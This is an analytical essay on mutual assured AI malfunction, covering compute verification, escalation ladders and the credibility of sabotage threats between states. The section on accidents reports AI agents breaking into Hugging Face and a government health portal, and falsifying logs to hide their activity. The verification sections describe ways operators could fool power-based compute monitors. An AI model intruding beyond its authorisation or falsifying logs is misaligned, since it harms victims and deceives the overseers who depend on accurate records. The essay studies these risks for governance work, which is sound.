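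Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have these problems. They are right about the technical obstacles, since a satellite can't photograph an algorithm under any doctrine. But the threat of sabotage gives a laboratory more reason to conceal its best work, and Arnold expects governments to put out false information that makes their own programmes look weaker.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, which a rival would accept to avoid being sabotaged. The threat could also push the rival to hide its project. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how hard hiding is. While a frontier project needs an enormous data centre, accepting inspections may be easier than concealing the site. As better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability,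 hiding becomes more attractive and the argument for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) gets weaker.

### Spying, declarations and inspections

A government can spy on a rival without anyone's permission, and its spies can find plans and algorithms that the rival would never declare. But the government can seldom publish what they find without exposing them, so it may struggle to convince its allies, or the rival itself, that the rival crossed a line. Someone who breaks into a laboratory's network to read its messages may also be able to damage its work, and the laboratory can't easily tell which the intruder intends. Hendrycks and colleagues put espionage on the lowest rung of their example escalation ladder.

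Declarations, in which a state lists its data centres and says what each one is for, are much cheaper. The state writes the list itself, so it may not be trustworthy, but even an untrustworthy declaration gives outsiders something to check. Confirming that a building contains the 20,000 chips its owner declared is easier than finding out from scratch what the building is.

Inspectors can check for violations, but only where the host lets them in. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare a nuclear plant with its design documents. In a data centre, the same comparison could reveal hidden rooms of undeclared chips, and cameras could show whether anyone later moved or tampered with the declared ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that many of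 the ideal technical tools don't exist yet, but that inspectors who can walk around a data centre can often do without them.

Inspectors might learn too much, however. In a 2020 article, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can endanger the state that opens up. Hendrycks and colleagues compare their plan to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments. Searching a laboratory's code reveals much more than an overflight does. For code searches, they propose AI inspectors that would examine code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was complying. They call the idea speculative, and both governments would still have to agree on who builds the inspector.

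### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has crossed the line. The monitoring system raises an alarm in 90 per cent of cases where the rival has crossed it, and in 10 per cent of cases where it hasn't. That sounds like a decent system. In 1,000 such cases, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
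| Rival has crossed the line | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Rival has not crossed the line | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32 per cent, are right. Most are false because innocent cases far outnumber crossings. For the same reason, catching every crossing would raise the figure only to 34 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would raise it to 83 per cent.

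A cautious government might be expected to wait for better odds than one in three. But this depends on what it fears. Let *C* be the cost of a mistaken attack and *L* the loss that a justified attack averts, and suppose that the state believes with probability *p* that its rival has crossed the line. If it attacks, it expects to lose (1 − *p*)*C* through error. If it waits, it expects to lose *pL*. It therefore attacks when

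*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

Again as an illustration, if *L* is nine times *C*, a belief of 10 per cent is enough for the state to attack. The alarm in the first example produced a belief of 32 per cent, so the state attacks, even though it will be wrong about two times out of three. It can reach this decision without being reckless or miscalculating. If *L* is more than 19 times *C*, the threshold falls below the original 5 per cent, and the state attacks without any alarm. People who believe that a rival's superintelligence would mean national extinction may well put *L* that high.

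The same table shows how monitoring could keep the peace. When the system raises no alarm, the chance that the rival has crossed the line falls from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. A state that trusted this result would hold back unless *L* were more than 171 times *C*. A very frightened state therefore benefits more from an all-clear it can believe than from a sensitive alarm.

The formula ignores the chance that an attack fails, which would reduce the loss it averts. If an attack worked only half the time, *L* in the example would fall to 4.5 times *C* and the threshold would rise to 18 per cent, still well below 32 per cent. The formula also ignores a state's other options, such as choosing a milder response, which would do less harm if it were a mistake, or looking for more evidence. A second alarm from an independent source would raise the state's belief to 81 per cent. But real sources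 are seldom independent. Two satellites that photograph the same cooling towers will mislead an analyst in the same way, and a deliberate deception may fool several agencies at once.

### How long a state has to respond

Looking for more evidence also takes time, and detection, decision and action must together take less than the breakout time.

Estimates of that time range from minutes to years. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a fast takeoff as one that takes "minutes, hours, or days". Arnold thinks a takeoff that fast would defeat any monitoring under MAIM. Abecassis worries about days to weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite months to years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives an example in which 18 months pass between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

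These estimates start and finish at different points, so they don't directly conflict. Even the slower ones leave less time than they appear to, because progress would probably speed up along the way. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds a mathematical model around the 18-month example, in which the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A government that needed to see half the progress before it was sure would have only about three months left.

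Gan mainly studies an agreed pause in which the leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop. If the follower secretly resumed on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and in the model their computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that waited two years before cheating would catch up in 5.74 months. The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9, the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would rule the agreement out from the start.

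Gan chose the inputs for illustration rather than estimating them, so the exact figures shouldn't be taken seriously. The mechanism is more convincing. If a pause on research lets hardware accumulate, cheating gets easier every month, which is a reason to limit chips, as Abecassis wants.

The shortage of time also gives each side a reason to move first. Arnold describes a spiral in which a government expects its rival to attack if the rival thinks the government is close to superintelligence, so the government attacks first. Better evidence would help stop this spiral only if it arrived early enough for both sides to use it.

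### Telling an accident from an attack

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems in two incidents that a victim could easily have taken for deliberate attacks. In one, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Owners rely on logs to find out what their systems have done, so false logs could mislead the owner as well as the victim. Australia later announced the other incident, in which an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal.

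If the 700 agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead of Hugging Face, the laboratory's engineers would have found hundreds of intruders that came from a leading American AI company and covered their tracks. Beijing would have had good reason to suspect sabotage. If it had asked Washington before OpenAI knew what its agents had done, American officials could have sincerely but wrongly denied any American involvement. The two governments have since agreed to set up an incident channel, which could carry an explanation quickly, but only after someone has worked out what happened.

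These were intrusions, so they would cross a line against sabotage or autonomous cyberattack but not one against recursion. They still expose a weakness in any declaration about AI. A company whose agents falsify their logs can report honestly on its systems and still be wrong. An arrangement that punishes false declarations as lies would punish some companies for accidents they hadn't discovered.

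### Verification methods by late 2026

In the spring of 2026 there was little evidence on how well outsiders could check what a chip was doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) found no study of how often power monitoring would misclassify other work as AI training. Several tests followed within months, and most try to distinguish training, which changes a model, from inference, which only uses it.

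Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested software that detects training from readings Nvidia's chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use. They took readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. On ordinary work, the software caught 98.9 per cent of training and raised false alarms on 3.06 per cent of other work. With the 5 per cent starting belief used above, an alarm from such a system would be right about 63 per cent of the time. They then tried to fool the software with 20 families of disguise. Against the hardest of those that were new to the software, its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent.

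A chip's own readings can also be faked, because the operator controls the software that reports them and could invent numbers or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 chip, so that an inspector could own the sensor. The probe's readings let them separate training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, on models new to their software. They tested four ways of disguising training. The software detected at least 99 per cent of training under three of them, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth, which mixes small updates to the model with large amounts of inference. Adding a check for the brief dip in power when a model is updated raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per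 cent.

Both of those methods need examples of forbidden work, and cheats can invent new disguises. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that uses the work a chip's owner has declared instead. An inspector records the current that the chip draws during that work, then flags anything that looks different. In November 2026 this method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

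One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good rate for one chip, but a data centre with 10,000 chips at the same rate would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine or filter them. Kimpson also stresses that an alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The owner may have made a mistake or run a harmless program. As in nuclear inspections, an alarm is a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation.

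More worryingly, an operator could corrupt the monitor so that the absence of an alarm falsely reassures a state. The inspector needs honest recordings of the declared work to set the alarm threshold, but the operator controls the chip while the inspector makes them. Kimpson found that slipping 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings was enough to hide the most elusive kind of training completely. The monitor raised no alarm on declared work either, so it appeared to be working perfectly. Testing it with ordinary training would not expose the problem, because it still caught such training more than 99 per cent of the time. Inspectors would therefore need to witness the original recordings and test the monitor with well-disguised training.

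Measuring how much computing a chip has done is harder than recognising the type of work. Some operations take more energy than others, and an operator can exploit the difference. Suppose it declares 100 units of work that could plausibly take between 1 and 1.5 joules each. If it does them for 1 joule each, it can spend another 50 joules on secret work and the meter reading will still fit the declaration. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work an operator could hide this way on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter alone could not exclude hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because the hidden work may use a faster, less precise number format. A schedule they designed to fool the meter hid at least 41 per cent. If inspectors could re-run the declared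 work themselves, under the tightest restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent. Power meters are much more useful for checking a declaration than for replacing one.

Nobody has yet shown that these methods work on a frontier project. Kimpson tested a model with 168 million parameters on one chip, far smaller than any model a government would worry about, and the disguises did not adapt to the monitor. For whole data centres, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a mathematical simulation of the power supply, not measurements from a real site.

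The tests can show that a chip is training a model, but the recursion line depends on whether people or AI systems are directing the research. An AI researcher that plans experiments and writes code is doing inference, just like a chatbot that answers customers. The training runs it orders would presumably draw the same current as runs ordered by a person. Even a perfect power monitor could not distinguish assisted research from a recursion, though it could do a lot to enforce a limit on large training runs. To check a recursion line, inspectors would need to see who approves the work, so they would again have to rely on company records, interviews and spies.

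If governments don't trust the monitors, they can fall back on a cruder check. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort in which states switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. This check works at any site the inspectors know about, whatever the software does, but the owners would lose all income from the services those chips had been running.

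## The ladder of responses

The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn made the escalation ladder famous in his 1965 book *On Escalation*. His ladder has 44 rungs. The lowest is an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and the highest is "spasm war", in which a country fires its whole arsenal. A review of the book in The Harvard Crimson (1965) counted six thresholds, which divide the rungs into seven groups.

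The lowest rungs are diplomatic gestures and formal declarations, followed by shows of force, mobilisation and conventional war. Nuclear weapons first appear at rung 15. The historian Lawrence Freedman, whom Prospect interviewed about Kahn, counts almost thirty ways of using them from there on. Kahn argued against the idea that the first nuclear explosion would lead straight to Armageddon. He wrote that many paths lead from a low-level crisis to all-out war, "none of which are necessarily or inexorably to be followed" (reprinted in Wohlstetter, *Herman Kahn*, 2010).

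A firebreak is a gap between rungs that both sides see as a change in kind. Kahn took the word from a Pentagon official, Alain Enthoven, who used it for the gap between conventional and nuclear weapons. Kahn thought no other line would be as clear or as easy to define once a war had started. But he believed that after two or three uses of nuclear weapons, it would no longer be a strong barrier to further use. For sabotage of AI projects, the nearest equivalent is the first use of physical force.

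### The example ladder for AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* has a much shorter ladder, with five rungs. Hendrycks and colleagues mark where covert sabotage, overt sabotage, physical force and wider hostilities begin. They don't rate the rungs by how visible or reversible they are, so the ratings below are rough judgements.

| Rung | Does the target notice? | Can the target recover? | Does the target know who did it? | What the target learns |
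|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Often not | It can't get its secrets back | Sometimes, after an investigation | Very little, since states spy on each other anyway |
| Covert sabotage | It notices poor results, but perhaps not the cause | Usually, by repeating the work | Seldom, and slowly | Nothing, if it blames a fault |
| Overt cyberattack | Yes | Usually, in days to months | Probably, though the attacker can deny it | Somebody wants the project stopped |
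| Physical attack | Yes, and so does everyone else | It can rebuild, but any deaths are permanent | Almost certainly, if the attacker uses missiles | The attacker will risk a war |
| Wider hostilities | Yes | Not fully | Yes | The dispute is no longer only about AI |

Espionage is a strange first rung on a ladder of responses because intelligence agencies spy on foreign AI projects whether or not anyone has crossed a line. A laboratory that discovers a spy therefore has no reason to think it has done anything new to provoke the spying. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect spies to identify targets for later sabotage.

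Covert sabotage is hidden interference that harms a project. This rung also includes stealing a trained model. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert sabotage because it can seriously disrupt a project "with minimal diplomatic fallout". They compare it to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges.

An overt cyberattack is one that the target is certain to notice. On the example ladder, this rung includes attacks on the power plants that supply a data centre. These plants usually supply homes and hospitals too, so attacking them might harm far more people than a missile strike on an isolated data centre, even though the missile strike is one rung higher.

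Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical attacks on data centres probably unnecessary but keep them on the ladder. The top rung covers large attacks on many data centres and threats against things unrelated to AI. At that point the two countries would be on the ordinary military ladder, where Kahn put a large conventional war at rung 12.

Delaney gives a longer and grimmer list of what China might do to American projects, in ascending order: cyberattacks, unattributed physical sabotage, frequent assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, and two kinds of nuclear attack. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. His list blurs the firebreak at physical force, because a saboteur who damages a building and leaves no trace has used force without openly crossing the line. Any ordering is also debatable. Delaney ranks assassinations below missile strikes,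 but a government might well find the murder of its best scientists harder to forgive than the loss of an empty building.

### The peaceful rungs

Both lists start with espionage or sabotage, while Kahn's starts with words. A government that suspects its rival of crossing a line could first protest, demand an inspection, restrict exports or impose sanctions. Delaney mentions sanctions and export controls only in a footnote, as pressure not directly related to AI.

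A protest is the weakest of these responses, but the only one in which a state says plainly which act it objects to. The sender is clearly identified, chooses who sees the protest, and can withdraw it. A state that damages a rival's project before protesting has skipped the easiest way to find out whether the two sides understood the line differently.

A demand for inspection can also correct mistakes. In the earlier example of a monitoring system, only 45 of 140 alarms were right. Suppose that the worried state answers every alarm by asking to inspect the site. Nine in ten guilty rivals refuse. So do three in ten innocent ones, because they have commercial or military secrets to protect. These figures are invented, like those in the original example, but they show what the question is worth:

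- About 69 rivals refuse, of whom about 41 are guilty. The chance that an alarm is right rises from 32 per cent to about 59 per cent.
- About 71 rivals agree, of whom only four or five are guilty. The chance falls to about 6 per cent, even before the inspectors arrive.

Once rivals learn that agreeing to an inspection makes them look innocent, more of the guilty ones will agree and try to hide the evidence. The inspection itself then has to be good enough to catch them.

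Export controls are harder to use as a response because the United States already uses them. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, before any agreement on red lines. If Washington tightened the controls after China crossed a red line, Chinese officials might see this as a continuation of existing policy. Washington also made its message less clear in 2025, when it agreed to let Nvidia sell some restricted chips in China in return for a share of the revenue.

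Trade measures can be reversed without rebuilding anything. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and weapons. After Trump and Xi met later that month, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a recent extension of its own export rules.

A peaceful response can still be severe. *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, a page on the fan-run Baloogan Campaign Wiki, lists a "peaceful" worldwide embargo or blockade as rung 20, above a small nuclear incident that could pass for an accident. Kahn ranked it that high partly because an embargo keeps hurting the target while it lasts. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil to restrain its expansion in Asia, and Japanese leaders decided to go to war before their reserves ran out. Cutting off all AI chips could put a rival in a similar position,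 with a stock of chips that loses value every year and a reason to use it soon.

### Why states respond in steps

States have several reasons to start low on the ladder. A mild response to a false alarm does less damage than a severe one, and it gives the rival a chance to back down without losing much. It also leaves the responding state something to threaten, since a state can't bargain by threatening to destroy a project it has already destroyed. Kahn thought that each side holds back from escalating mainly because it fears the other will react, or overreact. This fear works only while both sides still have something to lose.

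*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force, distinguishes two motives for escalating. Instrumental escalation aims at a direct advantage, such as delaying a project. Suggestive escalation sends a signal, usually that worse will follow. Sabotage could do both, but the two motives call for different tactics. A state that wants the longest delay should strike without warning where it will do the most damage, while one that wants to send a warning should announce itself and hold back most of its strength.

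A slow climb also uses up breakout time. Suppose a state needs three weeks at each rung to act, watch the reaction and decide what to do next. Five rungs then take 15 weeks, which might be too long if the recursion is fast. Successful sabotage regains some of that time. An operation that takes three weeks and sets the rival's project back by five leaves the state two weeks better off. Protests and inspection demands gain no time unless the rival stops work while it answers them. A state that fears a fast recursion would therefore be tempted to skip the peaceful rungs, which are best suited to catching mistakes.

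### Whether sabotage can carry a message

Hendrycks and Khoja rely on early sabotage to communicate a red line if talks fail, and Delaney makes the same point. He reasons that China wouldn't begin with nuclear weapons, so its first cyberattacks would show the United States where the line was and leave time to negotiate.

For this to work, the target has to realise that it was attacked, identify the attacker and connect the attack with the act that prompted it. Covert sabotage may fail at the first step, because large training runs constantly break down on their own. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 in 2024, or nearly eight a day, most of them from suspected or confirmed hardware faults. Engineers used to that many failures have little reason to read one more as a warning from Beijing. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that the unpredictability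 of training gives cover to many cyberattacks.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state that never learns who was responsible. That is true of deterrence by denial, which works as long as the project will probably fail. But a warning does depend on attribution, because a target that doesn't know which country attacked it can't work out whose red line it crossed or whom to negotiate with.

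The hardest step is working out which act provoked the attack. At any given time, a frontier laboratory may be training a larger model, automating more of its research, opening a data centre and signing a contract with the military. A cyberattack doesn't show which of these the attacker objected to. The attacker would have to explain, and that explanation would communicate the red line, while the sabotage would mainly show that the attacker was serious.

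*Covert Communication* (2017), by the political scientists Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo, makes the best case for secret signals. It examines covert interventions during the Cold War and argues that rivals often noticed them and took them as evidence of resolve. The operations were believable because they cost money and risked a wider conflict. Secrecy also let a leader respond to the message without the public demanding retaliation. Carson's work on the Korean War gives an example. Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft, and the Americans, who could hear Russian on the radio, said nothing in public. Both governments preferred a limited war to a public confrontation.

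These findings support covert sabotage only if the target can recognise it. The Soviet pilots were hidden from the public but not from the American military. Sabotage that imitates a fault is hidden from the target too, so it lacks the qualities that made Cold War covert action informative. The message might also not reach the government. Private companies run the AI projects in the United States, and a company that found an intruder might quietly repair the damage instead of telling the White House.

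Beijing could solve part of the problem by privately admitting the sabotage, which would tell Washington who did it and why. But Washington could then publish the confession. The laboratory would also know where to look for the weakness, so a state that plans to use it again would rather keep quiet.

Open attacks can also fail as messages. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study for the US Army, cites the American bombing of North Vietnam in Operation Rolling Thunder. Washington gradually intensified the bombing to convince Hanoi that its losses would be too great if it continued the war. Everyone knew who was bombing and why, but operational problems muddled the signal, and Hanoi was willing to accept the losses anyway.

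Covert sabotage also makes it harder to come back down the ladder. Kahn observed that one side can start a quarrel alone, but it usually takes two to make an agreement. If two governments agreed to stop sabotaging each other's AI projects, neither could prove that it had stopped. Training runs fail every day for unexplained reasons, and the first such failure after the agreement would look like a breach.

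### Where the two sides see different ladders

Mazarr and colleagues find that the ladder metaphor implicitly assumes both sides see the same rungs, put them in the same order and agree on which one they have reached. In practice each government has its own ladder, which it may not have thought about much before the crisis. Kahn knew this and drew up a hypothetical Soviet ladder that differed worryingly from his American one. British officials used to mock the whole scheme as "99 steps to Armageddon", Kevin Tebbit, a former head of Britain's Ministry of Defence, told Prospect.

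RAND gives a well-documented example of inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately but doesn't realise that its opponent will see the act as crossing a threshold. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target because the missiles suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders had not seen cruise missiles in that conflict before and took them for a major escalation. Better intelligence may not prevent such mistakes, because a government often decides how it feels about an attack only after it happens. RAND noted that American analysts could not confidently predict how their own government would react to the destruction of its satellites.

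AI invites this kind of misunderstanding because governments can rank attacks by their means or by their effects. The example ladder ranks attacks mostly by means, with all cyberattacks below all physical ones. American nuclear policy has been based on effects. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration said it would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, but that these could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on civilian infrastructure or nuclear command systems. The passage didn't mention cyberattacks, but one that crippled the power grid would fit. The Biden administration's 2022 review used more restrictive language, saying that nuclear weapons also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". Neither review specifies how much damage an attack must do to qualify.

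Hendrycks and Khoja use the possibility of a nuclear reply to cyberattack as evidence that vague threats can deter. That possibility is also a problem for the ladder they defend, because the two sides may rank the same attack differently. China might choose a cyberattack on power plants as a middle rung, well short of physical force, while American officials might judge it by its effects and place it near the top of their ladder. Delaney points out that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack on it may look more escalatory than the attacker intends. The risk would be greater if the same data centre trained a frontier model and processed warnings of missile launches, because an attack meant to slow the training could look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

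A ladder also gives a false sense of control by implying that every escalation is deliberate. "You cannot fall up a ladder," RAND remarks, but states can easily stumble into a wider war. Schelling preferred the image of two people roped together on a slope that gets steeper towards a chasm, where neither knows exactly which step will make them slip. Accidents like the Hugging Face break-in also happen without anyone deciding to escalate.

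### Experiments and war games on cyberattack

In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether people judge attacks by means or by effects. Their survey experiments described attacks on the United States with comparable effects and varied whether the attacker had used cyber, conventional or nuclear means. Respondents were considerably less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when they thought it had done as much damage as the other kinds of attack. The results suggest that the public sees a firebreak between cyberattack and physical force, even if American doctrine judges attacks by their effects.

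That firebreak may depend on whether anyone dies. Ryan Shandler and colleagues (2022) showed television news reports of invented cyber and conventional terror attacks on infrastructure to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Among the cyberattacks, only the lethal ones produced strong support for retaliation, which the researchers traced to anger more than to fear. An attack on a data centre's own machines would probably not produce such support, but one that cut power to a hospital might, because patients could die.

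War games provide evidence about people closer to decisions. Schneider reviewed six strategic games that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016. In five, the players launched cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had begun, because they worried about escalating the crisis. Players who suffered serious cyberattacks were nevertheless reluctant to respond with force. They seem to have been more afraid of how others would react than of the attacks themselves.

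In a larger study, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a game with 580 players. Teams acted as the leaders of a nuclear-armed country in a crisis. Some learned that they had a cyberweapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, some that their own system was vulnerable, some both and some neither. Teams with a cyberweapon they trusted were more inclined to plan aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Teams that feared for their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but they were more likely to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it. If confidence is more dangerous than fear, a state that believes it can reliably disable a rival's AI project may be more reckless than one that fears for its own.

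RAND undertook its 2008 study after uncontrolled escalation in a 2004 US Air Force war game surprised both the players and the organisers. This escalation was one of several such episodes in major games of the period.

Real events mostly fit the idea of a firebreak. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off an air strike and the United States carried out a cyberattack instead, which let him respond without killing anyone. The counterexample came a month earlier, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. But Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire, so they had crossed the firebreak before the bombing.

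None of this research covered superintelligence. People who tolerate a cyberattack on a bank may react quite differently to one on a project they consider vital to their country's survival. The apparent restraint also creates a problem for MAIM. If governments tolerate cyberattacks, then cyberattacks are relatively safe to use but not very frightening, and a state whose rival ignores them has to either give up or escalate to physical force.

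### The climb against Iran's nuclear programme

The effort to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons is the fullest real case of a ladder like the one proposed for AI. Governments used nearly every rung, though not in order. In July 2006 the United Nations Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, and that December it imposed its first sanctions on Iran, but Iran kept enriching.

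Covert sabotage came next. Researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has officially admitted it. The worm disabled about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the Natanz plant. American officials estimated that it had delayed the programme by 18 months to two years, but other analysts thought the delay was shorter, since Iran soon replaced the machines and produced more enriched uranium than before. The sabotage was designed to go unrecognised, so it could not send Iran a message. One of the people behind it told the journalist David Sanger that they expected the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence.

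Once Iran knew what had happened, it responded with cyberattacks of its own, but on different kinds of targets. American prosecutors later charged Iranian hackers with attacking dozens of American financial institutions between 2011 and 2013, and American officials also blamed Iran for a 2012 attack that wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Meanwhile, assassins killed four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. Iran blamed Israel for the killings and kept increasing its number of centrifuges.

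In 2012 the United States and the European Union returned to a peaceful rung of the ladder, sanctions, and made them much harsher. Europe stopped buying Iranian oil, Washington pressed other customers to buy less, and Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half. The sanctions didn't stop the nuclear programme by themselves, and by 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. But they gave Iran's leaders something to gain from a deal, and voters elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on getting the sanctions lifted. Iran also stayed below Netanyahu's limit on medium-enriched uranium, the one red line its enemies had stated precisely, by converting some of its stockpile into a form that was harder to use in a bomb.

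The 2015 agreement achieved more than any of the attacks. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, gave up 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and let inspectors monitor what remained. American officials estimated that its breakout time rose from two or three months to about a year. In return, the other parties lifted most of the nuclear sanctions. In May 2018 the United States left the agreement and reimposed its sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them. Pressure had brought Iran to the agreement, but the agreement broke down after Iran lost the assurance that complying would keep the sanctions off.

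From then on, each side's steps tended to provoke the other's. In April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz that Iran blamed on Israel, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran replied with missiles at an American base in Qatar, after giving enough warning that nobody died, and a ceasefire followed within a day. That missile attack is a rare example of a rung that worked as a message, because it was public and clearly Iran's, and both sides could see that Iran had chosen to do less than it could.

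The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon later put it at up to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with the international inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of its highly enriched uranium, the material the attackers feared most. The strikes did not settle the dispute, and war followed in 2026.

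Both sides of the MAIM debate can cite this case. When the 2025 strikes began, Iran still had no bomb, more than twenty years after the world learned of the Natanz plant. Repeated delays can add up, as Hendrycks and Khoja would expect. But Iran learned from the attacks to rebuild, disperse and retaliate, and only the agreement produced a long breakout time that outsiders could check.

AI would be a harder case than Iran's nuclear program, both for delaying a rival and for escalating against it. A two-year delay means less if the rest of the field keeps publishing better methods, which the delayed country can use when it resumes. Iran's enemies could escalate to bombing because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China both have them, so each would have to expect that the other might keep escalating too.

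## Whether the threat is believed

A threat of sabotage deters a rival only if the rival believes it. The rival has to judge whether the other state can carry out the threat, whether it would do so despite the consequences for itself, and how much damage the response would do. David Abecassis, in MIRI's checklist, treats these as separate conditions because a state can meet one without meeting the others. For example, the United States could destroy a Chinese data centre with a nuclear missile, but few people believe that it would.

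### How likely the response has to be

Suppose that a state gains *G* if its AI project succeeds and has *R* if it holds back. If the other state's response works, the project fails and the state loses *C*. Let *q* be the chance, as the state sees it, that the other side carries out its response and that the response works. Going ahead is then worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qC* on average, and the state holds back when that is less than *R*. Rearranged, the condition is

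*q* > (*G* − *R*)/(*G* + *C*).

The inequality in the first section charged the penalty whether or not the project succeeded. Here the state pays only if the response works. With *G* set at 100, purely as an illustration, the required chance is:

| Cost of the response (*C*) | Holding back is worth nothing (*R* = 0) | Holding back is worth 50 | Holding back costs 100 (*R* = −100) |
|---|---|---|---|
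| 10 | 91% | 45% | No chance is high enough |
| 50 | 67% | 33% | No chance is high enough |
| 900 | 10% | 5% | 20% |

The top row is close to pure denial, in which the target loses its project and little else. If the target gains nothing by holding back, denial has to be nearly certain to deter it. In the bottom row, the response is something like a war, and a one-in-ten chance of it is enough to deter the target. This is why punishment tempts a state that doubts its ability to sabotage.

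The last column describes a state that expects to be dominated by a rival that builds superintelligence first. Stopping is worse for that state than either of the milder responses, so even a fully believable threat of either cannot deter it. Assurance makes deterrence easier without the need for better weapons. Raising *R* from 0 to 50 halves the required chance in every row.

The chance *q* is also a product of will and capability. If a rival thinks the other state is 90 per cent likely to act, and the action 60 per cent likely to succeed, *q* is only 54 per cent. For *q* to reach 91 per cent, both figures have to be about 95 per cent.

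### What sabotage could achieve

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could come close to such figures. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier version of the model if someone interferes, so they lose only some progress. Because frontier computing is spread across different machines and operators, attacks on hardware tend to do only partial damage, as Stuxnet did. It would also be hard to hit enough of it with missiles.

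He had seen the same thing in two tabletop exercises about the race, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both slowed down but kept going. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development, though he admits that the sample is limited. The people who run such games also decide how well an attack works, so the results partly reflect their assumptions.

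Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raised a similar objection. As Mazarr later summarised it, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja see far fewer important targets. They argue that data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and that a powerful state could block hardware supply chains for months or years. The two sides disagree partly because interrupting one frontier project might take attacks on only a few sites, while stopping a country's whole AI industry would take hundreds.

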